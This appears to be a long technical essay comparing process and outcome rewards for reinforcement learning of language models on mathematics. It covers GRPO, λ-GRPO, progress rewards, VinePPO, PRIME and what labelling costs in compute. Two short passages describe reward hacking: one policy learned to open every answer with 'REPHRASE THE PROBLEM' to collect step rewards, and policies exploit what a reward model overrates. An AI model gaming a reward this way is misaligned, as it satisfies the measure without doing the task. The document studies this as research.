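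Totals can reveal the value of single steps if many openings and endings of solutions pass through the same state, because the data then contain them in many combinations. A fitted model might overrate one opening and underrate one ending by the same amount and still get their total right, but the error would show up when either is combined with a different one. The exception is when all the openings are off by the same amount and all the endings by the opposite amount. That error cancels in every combination, so it does no harm.

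"No harder up to polynomial factors" still allows a large difference. For a fixed error, the number of solutions in this bound grows with $H^3$, a factor of 1,000 for ten steps. This is an upper limit and the real number may be much lower, but even a factor of 10 would determine the outcome of most experiments in this field.

### How far the theorem reaches

The coverage condition is the main difficulty for a language model. The state is all the text written so far, so two different openings never lead to the same state, and the combinations the proof relies on don't occur. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, when discussing a related training method, that the step-level coefficient then essentially becomes the whole-solution coefficient. If a solution appears once in a million attempts in the data and in half the attempts of the trained policy, $C$ is at least 500,000. Guarantees for data with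 step rewards depend on the same coefficient, so the two kinds of data remain formally comparable, but neither guarantee is very useful at realistic sizes.

The theorem also assumes that the step rewards add up to the outcome. If the outcome is an answer check, the true step rewards of a correct four-step solution are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The step-level data then contain no more information than the total, so there is no gap between the two to close. Rollout labels estimate future success and don't fit this definition of a step reward, so the results that apply to Math-Shepherd are the ones about $Q^\mu$ and the advantage. Human judgements of whether each step is sound don't fit either, because a solution with two errors that cancel out still passes the answer check.

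PPO and GRPO sample new solutions as the policy changes, but the theorem applies only to data collected beforehand. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, extended the analysis to online learning. Their algorithm learns from outcomes alone, and the number of attempts it needs is proportional to $C_{\text{cov}}H^3/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors and factors for the complexity of the model. $\varepsilon$ is the allowed shortfall from the best policy, and $C_{\text{cov}}$ is the coverage coefficient for the best possible data distribution. This number is within about a factor of $H$ of what a comparable algorithm needs with step rewards.

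They also found environments where learning from outcomes is exponentially worse. In one class of two-step problems, where the reward depends on $d$ unknown parameters, a learner that sees the reward for each step needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts. A learner that sees only the total needs a number that grows exponentially in $d$. The positive result also applies only to an algorithm that searches jointly over reward models and value functions and deliberately favours optimistic estimates. Nobody trains language models this way, and Chen and colleagues describe this kind of optimisation as computationally inefficient, though they give a simpler version for environments without random transitions.

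Jia and colleagues conclude that any observed gap between outcome and process supervision probably comes from the algorithms rather than a basic lack of information. A step reward could still be useful in practice if it compensates for the weaknesses of PPO and GRPO, which people run on limited budgets.

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that training on outcome rewards alone can be very hard, and that feedback during generation can take a policy beyond what its base model could produce. With such feedback, the base model has to be good only at predicting the next token, not at producing whole correct sequences. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the policy gets each one right half the time. It completes the solution about once in a million attempts. With feedback after every step on whether that step was right, it would need about two tries per step, or 40 in all.

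But rollouts can't provide that feedback here. After a correct first step, a continuation by the same policy succeeds about once in 500,000 attempts, so eight continuations will almost certainly all fail and the step will get a label of 0, just like a wrong one. Labels from the policy's own rollouts are therefore uninformative where step feedback would help most. A stronger completer or a known solution could provide useful labels, but that would bring in outside knowledge.

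### Step-level credit inside ordinary GRPO

In the group of A and B, the credit and blame that plain GRPO gives their shared first line cancel, so only the later lines change in probability. The answer check in effect gives the shared line a neutral score and puts the credit and blame on the lines where the solutions differ, even though plain GRPO appears to give every token of a solution the same credit.

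Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, show that this holds in general. When several solutions in a group begin with the same tokens, the step reward for those tokens is the average outcome of those solutions. This is a rollout label in the Math-Shepherd sense, with the group's own solutions as the continuations. After the solutions diverge, each subset that continues with the same tokens gets its own average, and text found in only one solution gets that solution's outcome. Sullivan and Koller prove that GRPO with these step rewards has exactly the same training objective as GRPO with outcome rewards.

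At a shared token, all the solutions have the same token and context, so their updates raise or lower the same probability. Adding three separate advantages therefore has the same effect as adding their average three times.

The proof assumes that the objective weights every token in the group equally, as in DAPO and common software packages. The original GRPO averages within each solution first, so a shared token has less weight in a longer solution. The proof also assumes one update per batch, which makes PPO-style clipping irrelevant. If no solutions share a beginning, the theorem is still true, but the step rewards are the same as the outcome rewards.

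To see how often beginnings overlap, Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics problems. With groups of six, only 12 of 6,700 groups had no usable overlap, and with groups of 36 none of 1,100 did. This test is easy to meet, because two solutions need only share a few opening words that are not common to the whole group. The share of each solution covered by overlaps matters more, and it grew sharply as accuracy levelled off. The step-level signal was therefore richest when the policy had least left to learn, probably because its solutions had become more alike. The match must also be exact, so "72 − 40 = 32" and "subtract 40 to get 32" count as different steps.

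This hidden PRM adds no information to the outcome run, since it describes what the run already does. It also gives no signal in unanimous groups, where a separately trained PRM still can.

### A proposed correction

Sullivan and Koller argue that GRPO handles these step rewards badly. In their example, six solutions have outcomes of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, and the third, fourth and fifth begin with the same three tokens. Those three solutions average 0.33, while the group averages 0.42. After dividing the difference by the group's standard deviation, GRPO gives the shared tokens an advantage of −0.22 and applies it once in each of the three solutions. Training therefore makes these tokens less likely, even though the best solution in the group begins with them.

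Their modification, λ-GRPO, divides each token's contribution to the objective by the number of solutions that share it. The beginning in the example now counts once instead of three times. Its advantage is still negative, and according to the paper's limitations section, the method only reduces this problem.

I doubt that the factor of three is a flaw in itself. The current policy often writes this opening, and the solutions that follow from it do worse than average. An update meant to raise expected reward should weight each opening by how often it occurs. Dividing by the count gives rare openings more influence, which may help exploration, but the update then no longer targets expected reward.

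The experiments used two small models, each trained with two KL coefficients and groups of six. The table gives average accuracy in percent across five mathematics benchmarks.

| | Start | GRPO | λ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, no KL penalty | 51.8 | 48.4 | 55.8 |
| Qwen 1.5B, KL 0.04 | 51.8 | 53.9 | 57.4 |
| Llama 1B, no KL penalty | 8.1 | 8.4 | 10.0 |
| Llama 1B, KL 0.04 | 8.1 | 10.0 | 9.7 |

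λ-GRPO did better in 15 of the 20 individual comparisons. Its largest lead, 7.4 points, is over a GRPO run that had become worse than the starting model. In the healthier Qwen run with a KL penalty, the lead is 3.5 points, and most of it comes from AIME and AMC, where it amounts to three problems and two problems. On the 500 MATH problems, plain GRPO was ahead by 3.2 points. All four λ-GRPO runs did reach a higher peak on 125 validation problems, and on average they needed less than half as many training steps to get there. There was one run per setting, so the modification looks promising, but its effect on final accuracy is uncertain.

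### What counts as an outcome-only baseline

An outcome-only run can assign quite a lot of credit to individual steps. Under GRPO the amount depends on the group size, because larger groups contain more shared beginnings and more solutions behind each average. Under PPO it depends on how good the critic is. Sullivan and Koller also describe methods that create shared beginnings on purpose, by branching from partial solutions, and one that replaces PPO's critic with averages over continuations. All of them learn from final answers and none needs a trained PRM. If a process run beats GRPO with groups of four, a larger group might have provided the same benefit without step rewards.

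A fair baseline would therefore get the rollouts that the labels consumed. Labelling the first three steps of a four-step solution with eight continuations each takes 24 continuations, or about as much text as 12 full solutions. For a group of eight, the same amount of text would pay for a group of about 100. On a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time, a group of eight contains no correct answer in 66% of cases, and a group of 100 in less than 1%. (The cost per run is lower if one PRM serves several runs.)

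Sampling more solutions per question helped Gao and colleagues' 1.5B policy more than adding step rewards did, which suggests that a baseline that samples more solutions would be hard to beat.

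## Do rewards for progress speed up learning once labeling is paid for?

A process reward can reduce the number of training updates and still use more compute overall, because training a PRM takes many rollouts before the policy's own training begins. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) reported the speed-up that later work often cites. According to the paper, earlier PRMs with automatic labels had beaten outcome rewards by only 1–2% in reinforcement learning. Its own method beat outcome rewards by more than 6 percentage points and was five to six times as sample-efficient.

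### Progress under a second policy

Setlur and colleagues reward a step for the change it makes in the chance of a correct answer when a separate model finishes the solution. This model, the prover $\mu$, plays the part of Math-Shepherd's completer. If $s_h$ is the problem plus the text before step $h$, and $a_h$ is the step itself, the reward is the prover's advantage:

$$A^\mu(s_h, a_h) = Q^\mu(s_h, a_h) - Q^\mu(s_{h-1}, a_{h-1})$$

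A process advantage verifier (PAV) estimates this difference, so the prover doesn't have to run during reinforcement learning. The team sampled 20 continuations from each of many partial solutions, trained a language model to predict the share that succeed, and took the difference between its predictions before and after each step.

The policy $\pi$ then maximises the answer check plus a weighted sum of progress:

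$$\ell(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\text{answer check}] + \alpha \sum_{h} \mathbb{E}_{s_h \sim d_h^{\pi'}}\, \mathbb{E}_{a_h \sim \pi}\big[A^\mu(s_h, a_h)\big]$$

Here $\pi'$ is the policy before the update and $d_h^{\pi'}$ is the distribution of partial solutions it generates. The resulting update credits each step with $Q^\pi(s_h,a_h) + \alpha A^\mu(s_h,a_h)$, which is the policy's own chance of success after the step plus the progress from that step alone, weighted by $\alpha$.

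For the pencil problem, suppose the prover's chances of success are those in the previous section's table, and let $\alpha$ be 5, the weight the team used for its smaller model. The correct first line of solution B then earns 5 × 0.08 = 0.4 for progress, even though the final answer is wrong. The mistake in step 2 loses 5 × 0.76 = 3.8.

This method has to take its partial solutions from the old policy. If they came from the policy being optimised, the performance difference lemma would turn the sum into $J(\pi) - J(\mu)$, so the second term of the objective would only repeat the first, and the choice of prover would make no difference. The drawback of using the old policy is that the guarantee for potential-based shaping no longer applies. A step that helps the prover earns a reward even if the policy itself cannot make use of it.

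### Provers that are too weak or too strong

Setlur and colleagues argue that the prover should differ from the policy. With $\mu = \pi$, the average update points in the same direction as with the answer check alone. They suggest a best-of-$K$ prover, which writes $K$ solutions with the policy and succeeds if at least one is correct. From a step where the policy succeeds with probability $Q^\pi$, this prover succeeds with probability

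$$Q^\mu = 1 - (1 - Q^\pi)^K$$

The next table applies the formula to two invented problems. On the hard one, the policy succeeds 10% of the time after a good step and 2% after a bad one. On the easier one, the figures are 60% and 40%. Two steps from the same partial solution have the same starting value, so their rewards differ by as much as their success rates do.

| Prover | Hard: good step | Hard: bad step | Gap | Easier: good step | Easier: bad step | Gap |
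|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy itself ($K$ = 1) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Best of 4 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| Best of 16 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Best of 256 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A weak prover fails after both steps and a strong one recovers from both, so rewards based on either prover don't favor the good step. The right strength also depends on the problem. Best of 16 is an excellent prover for the hard problem but useless for the easier one, and hard problems become easier as the policy improves during training.

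The team tested the idea on an artificial task where the policy had to produce a hidden string of five tokens within a sequence of ten. Adding the prover's advantages made learning about ten times as sample-efficient, but only for provers in a middle range of strength. This test used nearly exact advantages, so it didn't measure the effect of errors in a trained PAV. Provers of middling strength also worked best when the team used PAVs to guide a search for solutions at test time. For a 2-billion-parameter policy, a best-of-4 prover worked better than a best-of-2 or best-of-32 prover. For a 27-billion-parameter policy, a 9-billion-parameter prover worked better than the policy itself.

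Their theorem states that the gain from one small update grows with the variance of $A^\mu$ across the policy's possible steps, provided that prover and policy don't disagree too much. However, the printed proof reverses a sign when it bounds the gain by the change in average $A^\mu$. Working out the same update directly, with learning rate $\gamma$, gives

$$\text{gain} \approx \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\text{Var}_{a \sim \pi}(A^\pi) + \alpha\, \text{Cov}_{a \sim \pi}(A^\pi, A^\mu)\big]$$

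The first term is the gain from the answer check alone, and the second is the prover's contribution. A large variance in $A^\mu$ is therefore not enough for the prover to improve accuracy. If the current policy always fails after either of two steps, a prover that distinguishes them adds nothing to accuracy at that update, though it may help later if the policy learns to finish the solution. The advice to use best-of-$K$ provers still holds after the correction, because such a prover always ranks steps in the same order as the policy. On the hard problem in the table, the best-of-16 prover contributes almost seven times as much as the policy would as its own prover.

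### What the policies gained

The training experiments used Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned each model on MATH, then on its own correct solutions, and started both kinds of reinforcement learning from the resulting model.

The formula for the baseline's objective contains only a rule that checks the final answer against the known one, although the paper calls the baseline "ORM-RL", which suggests a trained outcome reward model. The reported advantage is therefore over this rule, a more demanding comparison than Math-Shepherd's.

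Process training raised accuracy over the starting policy by 11 points for the 2B model and by 15 points for the 9B model. In both cases it finished more than 7 points ahead of the outcome run (the abstract has "more than 6"). With process training, the 2B model reached the outcome run's accuracy in about a sixth of the training iterations, and the curve for the 9B model looked similar.

The process-trained policies also did better when given many attempts. Pass@N is the share of problems solved at least once in $N$ attempts. For every $N$ up to 128, the 2B process-trained policy was more than 7 points ahead of the outcome-trained one. From 64 attempts on, the outcome-trained policy did worse than the fine-tuned model did before reinforcement learning, probably because its solutions had become too similar. Among problems that the fine-tuned model did not solve in 256 attempts, the process-trained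 policy solved substantially more than the outcome-trained one. This effect is much larger than the one Gao and colleagues found. Their step rewards changed success over 16 attempts by less than half a point.

Rewarding progress rather than the chance of success seems to have mattered. When the team rewarded the chance of success ($Q^\mu$) instead of progress ($A^\mu$), the policies learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". That line doesn't change the chance of success, so it earns a full $Q^\mu$ but an advantage of about 0.

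The theory about provers explains these results less well. The team tried the fine-tuned 2B and 9B models as provers, rather than best-of-$K$ provers, and the 2B model worked better for both policies. By the team's own argument, this prover should have added little to the 2B policy at first, because it was very close to the model that training started from. Both provers also soon fell behind the policies they were helping to train.

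A simpler explanation is that the baseline's updates were very noisy, because it used REINFORCE, the basic return-minus-baseline algorithm, with only 32 solutions per update. A PAV gives each step a less random score, which helps more when there are few solutions. The small batch may therefore account for some of the sixfold speed-up.

### Fresh rollouts instead of a reward model

In *VinePPO*, published the same month, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested this simpler explanation more directly. They kept the answer check as the only reward and used no trained step scorer. For each solution the policy wrote, they used the current policy to sample nine continuations from the start of each step, and took the share of correct answers as the value of that point. A step's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it, plus any reward received at that step.

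These values are noisy but correct on average, and they stay up to date because the current policy produces them. The design therefore separates the effect of credit assignment from errors in a reward model.

Setlur and colleagues describe this method as the special case $\mu = \pi$, where the update is the same as with outcome rewards alone. The two updates match only on average, and the extra rollouts make this method's updates less noisy. If the policy succeeds half the time after a given step, the reward for a single final answer has a standard deviation of 0.5, while the average reward for nine answers has a standard deviation of 0.17.

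The comparison used RhoMath (1.1 billion parameters) and DeepSeekMath (7 billion), each fine-tuned separately on GSM8K and on MATH. All methods trained on 64 solutions per question. The team tuned PPO's settings extensively and used the same ones for VinePPO, which if anything favours PPO. They chose checkpoints using separate validation problems and averaged accuracy over 16 evaluation rounds. VinePPO had the highest accuracy for both models on both datasets, ahead of PPO and GRPO, and its lead was larger on MATH.

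The team also checked PPO's critic against more accurate values estimated from 256 continuations per step. The critic did well on the usual statistical measure, explaining 70–90% of the variation in values. But when it had to pick the best of five possible next steps, it did little better than chance for most of training. Much of the score on the statistical measure comes from telling easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help with choosing the next step within a problem.

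This doesn't show that the critic's errors caused all of PPO's deficit. The PPO runs used λ = 1, where the critic serves only as a baseline, so its errors add noise without changing the average update. VinePPO predicts more accurately, but it also averages nine outcomes where PPO uses one, so its updates would be less noisy than PPO's even if PPO's critic were perfect.

### Updates, rollouts, operations and hours

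On MATH, the 7B model trained with VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer updates and 1.51 times less time on the same hardware. For the 1.1B model, the reported figures are 9 times fewer updates and 3.0 times less time.

The figures for the 7B model agree with the measured time per update, which was 583 seconds for VinePPO and 312 seconds for PPO. Each VinePPO update took 1.87 times as long, so 2.8 times fewer updates should cut total time by a factor of 1.5. For the 1.1B model, the times were 380 and 80 seconds, so 9 times fewer updates should cut total time by a factor of 1.9, not 3.0. Update times may have varied over the run, but the smaller saving is safer to rely on.

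Other ways of counting give very different results. In a solution with eight equal steps, nine continuations from the start of each step contain as much text as about 40 full solutions. A common rule of thumb is that if generating a solution takes one unit of computation, a training pass over it takes three, because the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. PPO made two training passes over each solution with both the policy and the critic, so each solution took 1 + 2 × (3 + 3) = 13 units. VinePPO has no critic, but the continuations bring its total to about 47.5 units per solution.

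| Cost of reaching PPO's best accuracy (7B, MATH) | VinePPO as a multiple of PPO |
|---|---|
| Updates | 0.36 |
| Solutions trained on | 0.36 |
| All text generated (estimate) | 15 |
| Operations (estimate) | 1.3 |
| Hours | 0.66 |

The same experiment therefore shows a nearly threefold gain, a 1.5-fold gain, or a large loss, depending on the measure. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) warns that a reward can do better per update but worse per token, and that counting only tokens can be misleading about GPU-hours because generating text in large batches takes less GPU time than training on it.

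Hours are the most practical measure, but they depend on the software. VinePPO's extra generation added 271 seconds per update. If better training code saved 156 seconds per update in both methods, PPO would take 156 seconds and VinePPO 427, or 2.7 times as long. VinePPO's lead in hours would almost vanish, although neither algorithm had changed.

Still, VinePPO's time includes all the work of valuing steps. This makes it better evidence of a net saving than the sixfold figure for PAVs or PURE's claim of matching the answer check in 30% of the updates, since neither figure includes labeling or training the scorer.

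### The labelling bill

Wang, Li and colleagues list the computing needed for continuations first among Math-Shepherd's limitations, but expect it to cost far less than human annotation. The paper doesn't give the average number of steps in its 440,000 labelled solutions, so the table below shows estimates for three possible averages. The estimates assume eight continuations for every step except the last, with the average continuation half as long as a full solution.

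| Steps per solution | Continuations | Equivalent full solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.6 million | 5.3 million |
| 6 | 17.6 million | 8.8 million |
| 10 | 31.7 million | 15.8 million |

By comparison, a PPO run in Kazemnejad and colleagues' experiment made 1,000 updates with 512 solutions each, or 512,000 solutions in total. If each solution has six steps, labeling requires about as much text as 17 such runs.

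Setlur and colleagues labelled more than 300,000 partial solutions with 20 continuations each. That makes at least 6 million continuations, or about as much text as 3 million full solutions. Their reinforcement learning generated far fewer solutions, with 320,000 in the 2B run (10,000 updates of 32 each) and half as many in the 9B run. A sixfold speed-up saves the 2B run about 267,000 solutions, which is less than a tenth of the text generated for the labels.

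Counting only generated text overstates labeling's share of the compute, because the policy also has to train on its own rollouts, while labeling rollouts only have to be generated. The next table therefore counts operations, where one unit is the compute the policy needs to generate one solution. The assumptions for Math-Shepherd's data are six steps, a PPO run of 512,000 solutions with one training pass over each, and a speed-up of 2, since the paper doesn't report one. For the PAV, the table uses the reported speed-up of 6. The PAV had 9 billion parameters and the policy had 2 billion, so scoring one solution takes about 4.5 units.

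| Millions of units | Math-Shepherd's labels, 7B policy | PAV, 2B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | 8.8 | 3.0 |
| Training the reward model | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| Outcome run | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Process run to the same accuracy | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Saving per run | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Runs needed to repay the cost | 7 | 5 |

These figures are rough and leave out some computation, such as sampling the solutions to be labelled. But they show that in both cases, a single run saves less computation than the reward model takes to build. With labelling and PAV training included, the first PAV run needs about 3.5 times as many operations as the outcome run to reach the same accuracy.

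The general condition is simple. If the reward model costs $B$ and a process run saves $C_{\text{outcome}} - C_{\text{process}}$, it pays for itself after

$$n = \frac{B}{C_{\text{outcome}} - C_{\text{process}}}$$

runs. Even an infinite speed-up could save no more than $C_{\text{outcome}}$ per run, so with these numbers both reward models would still need three or four runs.

This calculation leaves out that the process-trained Gemma models, after reaching the baseline's accuracy sooner, went on to exceed it by 7 points. If the outcome run could never have reached that level, the benefit can't be measured in saved updates. Testing this would have required giving the baseline the same amount of compute. With the operations that the full 2B process run used, including those for the labels and the PAV, the outcome run could have trained on about 157 solutions per update instead of 32, which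 would have made its updates considerably less noisy.

### When reuse pays

Five or seven runs is not many for a laboratory that trains several models, repeats runs with different seeds and tunes settings. Math-Shepherd used the same reward model to train two policies. Setlur and colleagues tried a range of values for $\alpha$ on a validation set. Each value would have needed its own PAV-based run, but all the runs could have shared one PAV.

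The calculation assumes that an old reward model works as well for a new policy, which is doubtful. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes rollout labels as highly sensitive to the policy that generates them. Math-Shepherd's PRM was already less useful as a judge after one round of training. The PAVs are more encouraging because they kept helping after their provers had become weaker than the policy, though only within a single run. If each new policy needs fresh labels, reusing an old reward model saves very little.

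Longer training runs make up for the compute spent on labelling sooner. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million solutions with GRPO, which has no critic, so each solution takes about 4 units. With a speed-up of 2, a process run would save about 8 million units, and two runs would save enough to cover a reward model that took as much compute as Math-Shepherd's. But R1-Zero's solutions are also much longer, and the compute needed for labelling, measured in full solutions, grows with the number of steps. At 100 steps per solution, labelling 440,000 solutions would take as much text as 174 million full solutions, and it would take more than 20 runs to save that much compute.

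Researchers can reduce the work of labelling by labelling fewer steps. *ReARTeR* (2025) uses a procedure called OmegaPRM, which finds the first error in a solution by binary search. It tests a step near the middle, then continues in the later half if the solution can still succeed from there and in the earlier half if it can't. This takes about 4 tests instead of 15 for a 16-step solution, and about 7 instead of 99 for a 100-step solution. However, a mistaken test can send the search into the wrong half, and mistakes are common on hard problems.

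Setlur and colleagues used a related strategy, labeling only the steps up to the first one after which the chance of success drops to 0. In test-time search, PAVs trained on these data did better than PAVs trained on randomly chosen solutions, especially when there were few solutions to label. They also found that a small budget should go toward more solutions with fewer continuations each, and a large one toward more continuations per step. A team that copies Math-Shepherd's fixed eight continuations for every step is therefore probably using more compute than it needs to.

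## Do step rewards learned during training do better than fixed ones?

A PRM learns from solutions that some model wrote before reinforcement learning began. As training changes the policy, its solutions look less like those examples, and the PRM's scores become less reliable. The policy learns to produce whatever the PRM overrates, so scoring errors that did little harm at the start can come to dominate the reward. The repetitive solutions that PURE's PRM failed to penalise are a likely example, since its training data contained none. The obvious remedy is to keep retraining the PRM on the policy's latest solutions, but labelling them by Math-Shepherd's method would require eight continuations per step at every update.

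*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRIME, which retrains its step scorer throughout the run. This requires no labels for individual steps, only the answer check's results on the policy's latest solutions.

### Token rewards from outcome labels

The scorer builds on a result by Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*. Their ORM scores a solution $y$ by comparing the probabilities that two language models assign to it. One is a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the other, $\pi_\phi$, is the model they train:

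$$r_\phi(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the scale and is 0.05 in PRIME. To train $\pi_\phi$, the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns the score into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the predicted probability that the answer is right. With $r_o$ as the result of the answer check, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,r_o \log \sigma(r_\phi(y)) - (1 - r_o)\log\big(1 - \sigma(r_\phi(y))\big)$$

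Minimising it makes correct solutions more probable under $\pi_\phi$ than under the reference model, and wrong ones less probable.

A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token. Each term is that token's reward:

$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

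It isn't obvious that these terms mean anything individually, because a total can be divided in many ways. Suppose the reference model continues a partial solution $y_{\le t}$ in every possible way, and we average the ratio $\pi_\phi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ over the results. The reference model's probabilities for the continuations cancel, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \,\Big|\, y_{\le t}\right] = \frac{\pi_\phi(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})} \sum_{\text{continuations}} \pi_\phi(\text{continuation} \mid y_{\le t})$$

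The last sum is 1. Taking logarithms and multiplying by $\beta$ shows that the token rewards so far add up to a kind of average of the final scores still reachable from this point. It lies between the ordinary mean, which corresponds to Math-Shepherd's soft label, and the maximum, which corresponds to the hard label. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) defines its step reward in much the same way but computes it from completions sampled from the reference model. Yuan and colleagues' version needs no completions, and they estimate that collecting Math-Shepherd's step labels takes 38.8 times as much computing as training an ORM.

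The identity holds for any pair of language models, even badly trained ones. It averages the reward model's own final scores, so a token that the model wrongly associates with success gets a positive reward.

The next table shows invented probabilities for the pencil problem, covering only the token that gives each line's result. Each arrow points from the reference model's probability to the reward model's.

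| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, result | 72 | 32 | 8 | 13 |
| A, probability | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.90 → 0.97 | 0.96 → 0.98 | 0.97 → 0.98 |
| A, token reward | 0 | +0.004 | +0.001 | +0.001 |
| B, result | 72 | 28 | 7 | 12 |
| B, probability | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.04 → 0.005 | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.97 → 0.97 |
| B, token reward | 0 | −0.104 | 0 | 0 |

The reward for 28 is 0.05 × log(0.005/0.04) = −0.104. This penalty is much larger than any of the rewards in A, partly because the method limits the rewards for correct solutions. If the reference model solves a problem half the time, $\pi_\phi$ can at most double the combined probability of all correct solutions. Correct solutions written by the reference model then score at most 0.05 × log 2 = 0.035 on average, compared with 1 from the answer check. Penalties for wrong solutions have no such limit. The limit on correct solutions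 loosens once the policy's solutions differ from the reference model's.

### One training cycle

The policy, the reward model and the reference model all start as copies of the same fine-tuned model, so every token reward is initially 0 and PRIME begins as ordinary outcome training. In each cycle, the policy generates four solutions to each of 256 problems. The answer check returns 1 or 0 for mathematics and the share of tests passed for programming. PRIME then discards problems on which the policy's accuracy is outside a middle range.

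The reward model scores every token of the remaining solutions, then takes a training step on those solutions and their check results. Scoring the tokens again after this update made the reward model more accurate but barely changed the policy's training reward, so the default is to score once.

To combine the two rewards, Cui and colleagues use RLOO, which takes as its baseline the average reward of the *other* solutions to the same problem. Without discounting, the advantage of token $t$ in solution $i$, out of $K$ solutions, is

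$$A^i_t = \sum_{s \ge t}\big[r_\phi(y^i_s) - b_i\big] + r_o(y^i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_o(y^j)$$

where $b_i$ is the average reward per token in the other solutions. PPO's clipped update then changes the policy, without a critic. If the four result tokens were the whole of each solution, the advantages for A and B would be:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.11 | +1.08 | +1.05 | +1.03 |
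| B | −1.11 | −1.11 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The shared first line cancels out, and the line with the mistake is penalized about 11% more than the lines after it. Most of each advantage still comes from the answer check, although the token rewards can add up to more in a solution of several hundred tokens. PRIME's results therefore apply to token rewards added to the answer check, and don't show that token rewards could replace it.

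### PRIME against the answer check alone

Both runs in the controlled comparison started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B after supervised training on 230,000 worked examples. Reinforcement learning then used 457,000 mathematics and 27,000 programming problems, with the KL penalty set to 0. The baseline used RLOO with the answer check as its only reward.

After 240 training steps, PRIME's average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 41.0%. The paper prints an average of 36.9% for the baseline, but the seven accuracies in that row average 38.1%, so either the average or one of the accuracies is a misprint. If the individual accuracies are right, PRIME's lead is 2.9 points rather than 4.1, and the baseline's gain over the starting model is about three quarters of PRIME's. The 15.1% improvement reported in the abstract is PRIME's gain over the starting model after 592 steps.

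The team repeated the comparison with three other algorithms. The table shows average accuracy in percent over the same benchmarks.

| Algorithm | Answer check | Check + PRIME | Difference | Difference on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 38.1 | 41.0 | +2.9 | +5.0 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 | +1.8 | +3.8 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 | +1.7 | +1.8 |
| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 | +3.6 | +3.8 |

PRIME did better in 24 of the 28 comparisons and worse in two. With RLOO, its lead came from six of the seven benchmarks, while PURE's came mostly from one 40-problem test. This is some of the better evidence for adding step rewards to an answer check.

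The size of the gain is less certain. The 5-point lead on MATH-500 is 1.8 standard errors, assuming the two results are independent. PRIME's average also went from 36.8% at step 80 to 36.5% at step 160, then jumped to 41.0% at step 240, so a comparison at a single checkpoint could easily be off by a few points. Longer runs give better evidence. Over 800 steps, PRIME stayed ahead and finished with a lead of 3.7%. With 16 solutions per problem instead of four, the lead was about 4.4%, so the token rewards still helped with larger groups. However, the team didn't compare 16 solutions without PRIME to four with it.

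Unanimous groups probably explain little of the lead, because the accuracy filter should remove most of them and the team says both runs used the same settings.

Cui and colleagues also report that PRIME is 2.5 times as sample-efficient and improves performance by 6.9%. Both figures refer to the reward from the answer check on *training* problems. PRIME reached the baseline's final training reward in 40% of the steps, with the same number of policy rollouts per step. Each step took 680 seconds instead of 531, or 28% longer (the paper's text gives 24%), and nearly all of the extra time went to updating the reward model. PRIME therefore reached that reward in about half the time (0.40 × 1.28 = 0.51). It needs no labelled steps and no reward model trained in advance, so, unlike the PAVs, it has no initial labelling work to make up for over later runs.

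PRIME's time advantage over VinePPO is much larger. In the team's own reproduction with RhoMath 1.1B, 96 training steps took 1.22 hours with PRIME and 13.94 hours with VinePPO. Final accuracy on MATH-500 was 18.8% with PRIME and 18.4% with VinePPO, a difference of two problems.

### Frozen and updated reward models

To test whether updating the reward model during training matters, the team trained a separate one, EurusPRM, on about 500,000 additional solutions by Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. They ran PRIME once with EurusPRM frozen and once with it updated, and compared both runs with the default, in which the reward model starts from the policy's fine-tuned model.

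The default had the highest training reward and test accuracy, followed by the updated EurusPRM and then the frozen one. The team also measured how often each reward model scored a correct solution above a wrong one. The frozen model started high on this measure but gradually got worse as the policy changed, while both updated models improved.

The two EurusPRM runs are the cleanest comparison because they differ only in whether the reward model was updated during training. The default's lead over the updated EurusPRM must have a different cause, since both were updated. Cui and colleagues suspect that training on other models' solutions hurt EurusPRM, whereas the default was trained only on the policy's own. If so, the extra training data did harm even when the reward model was updated.

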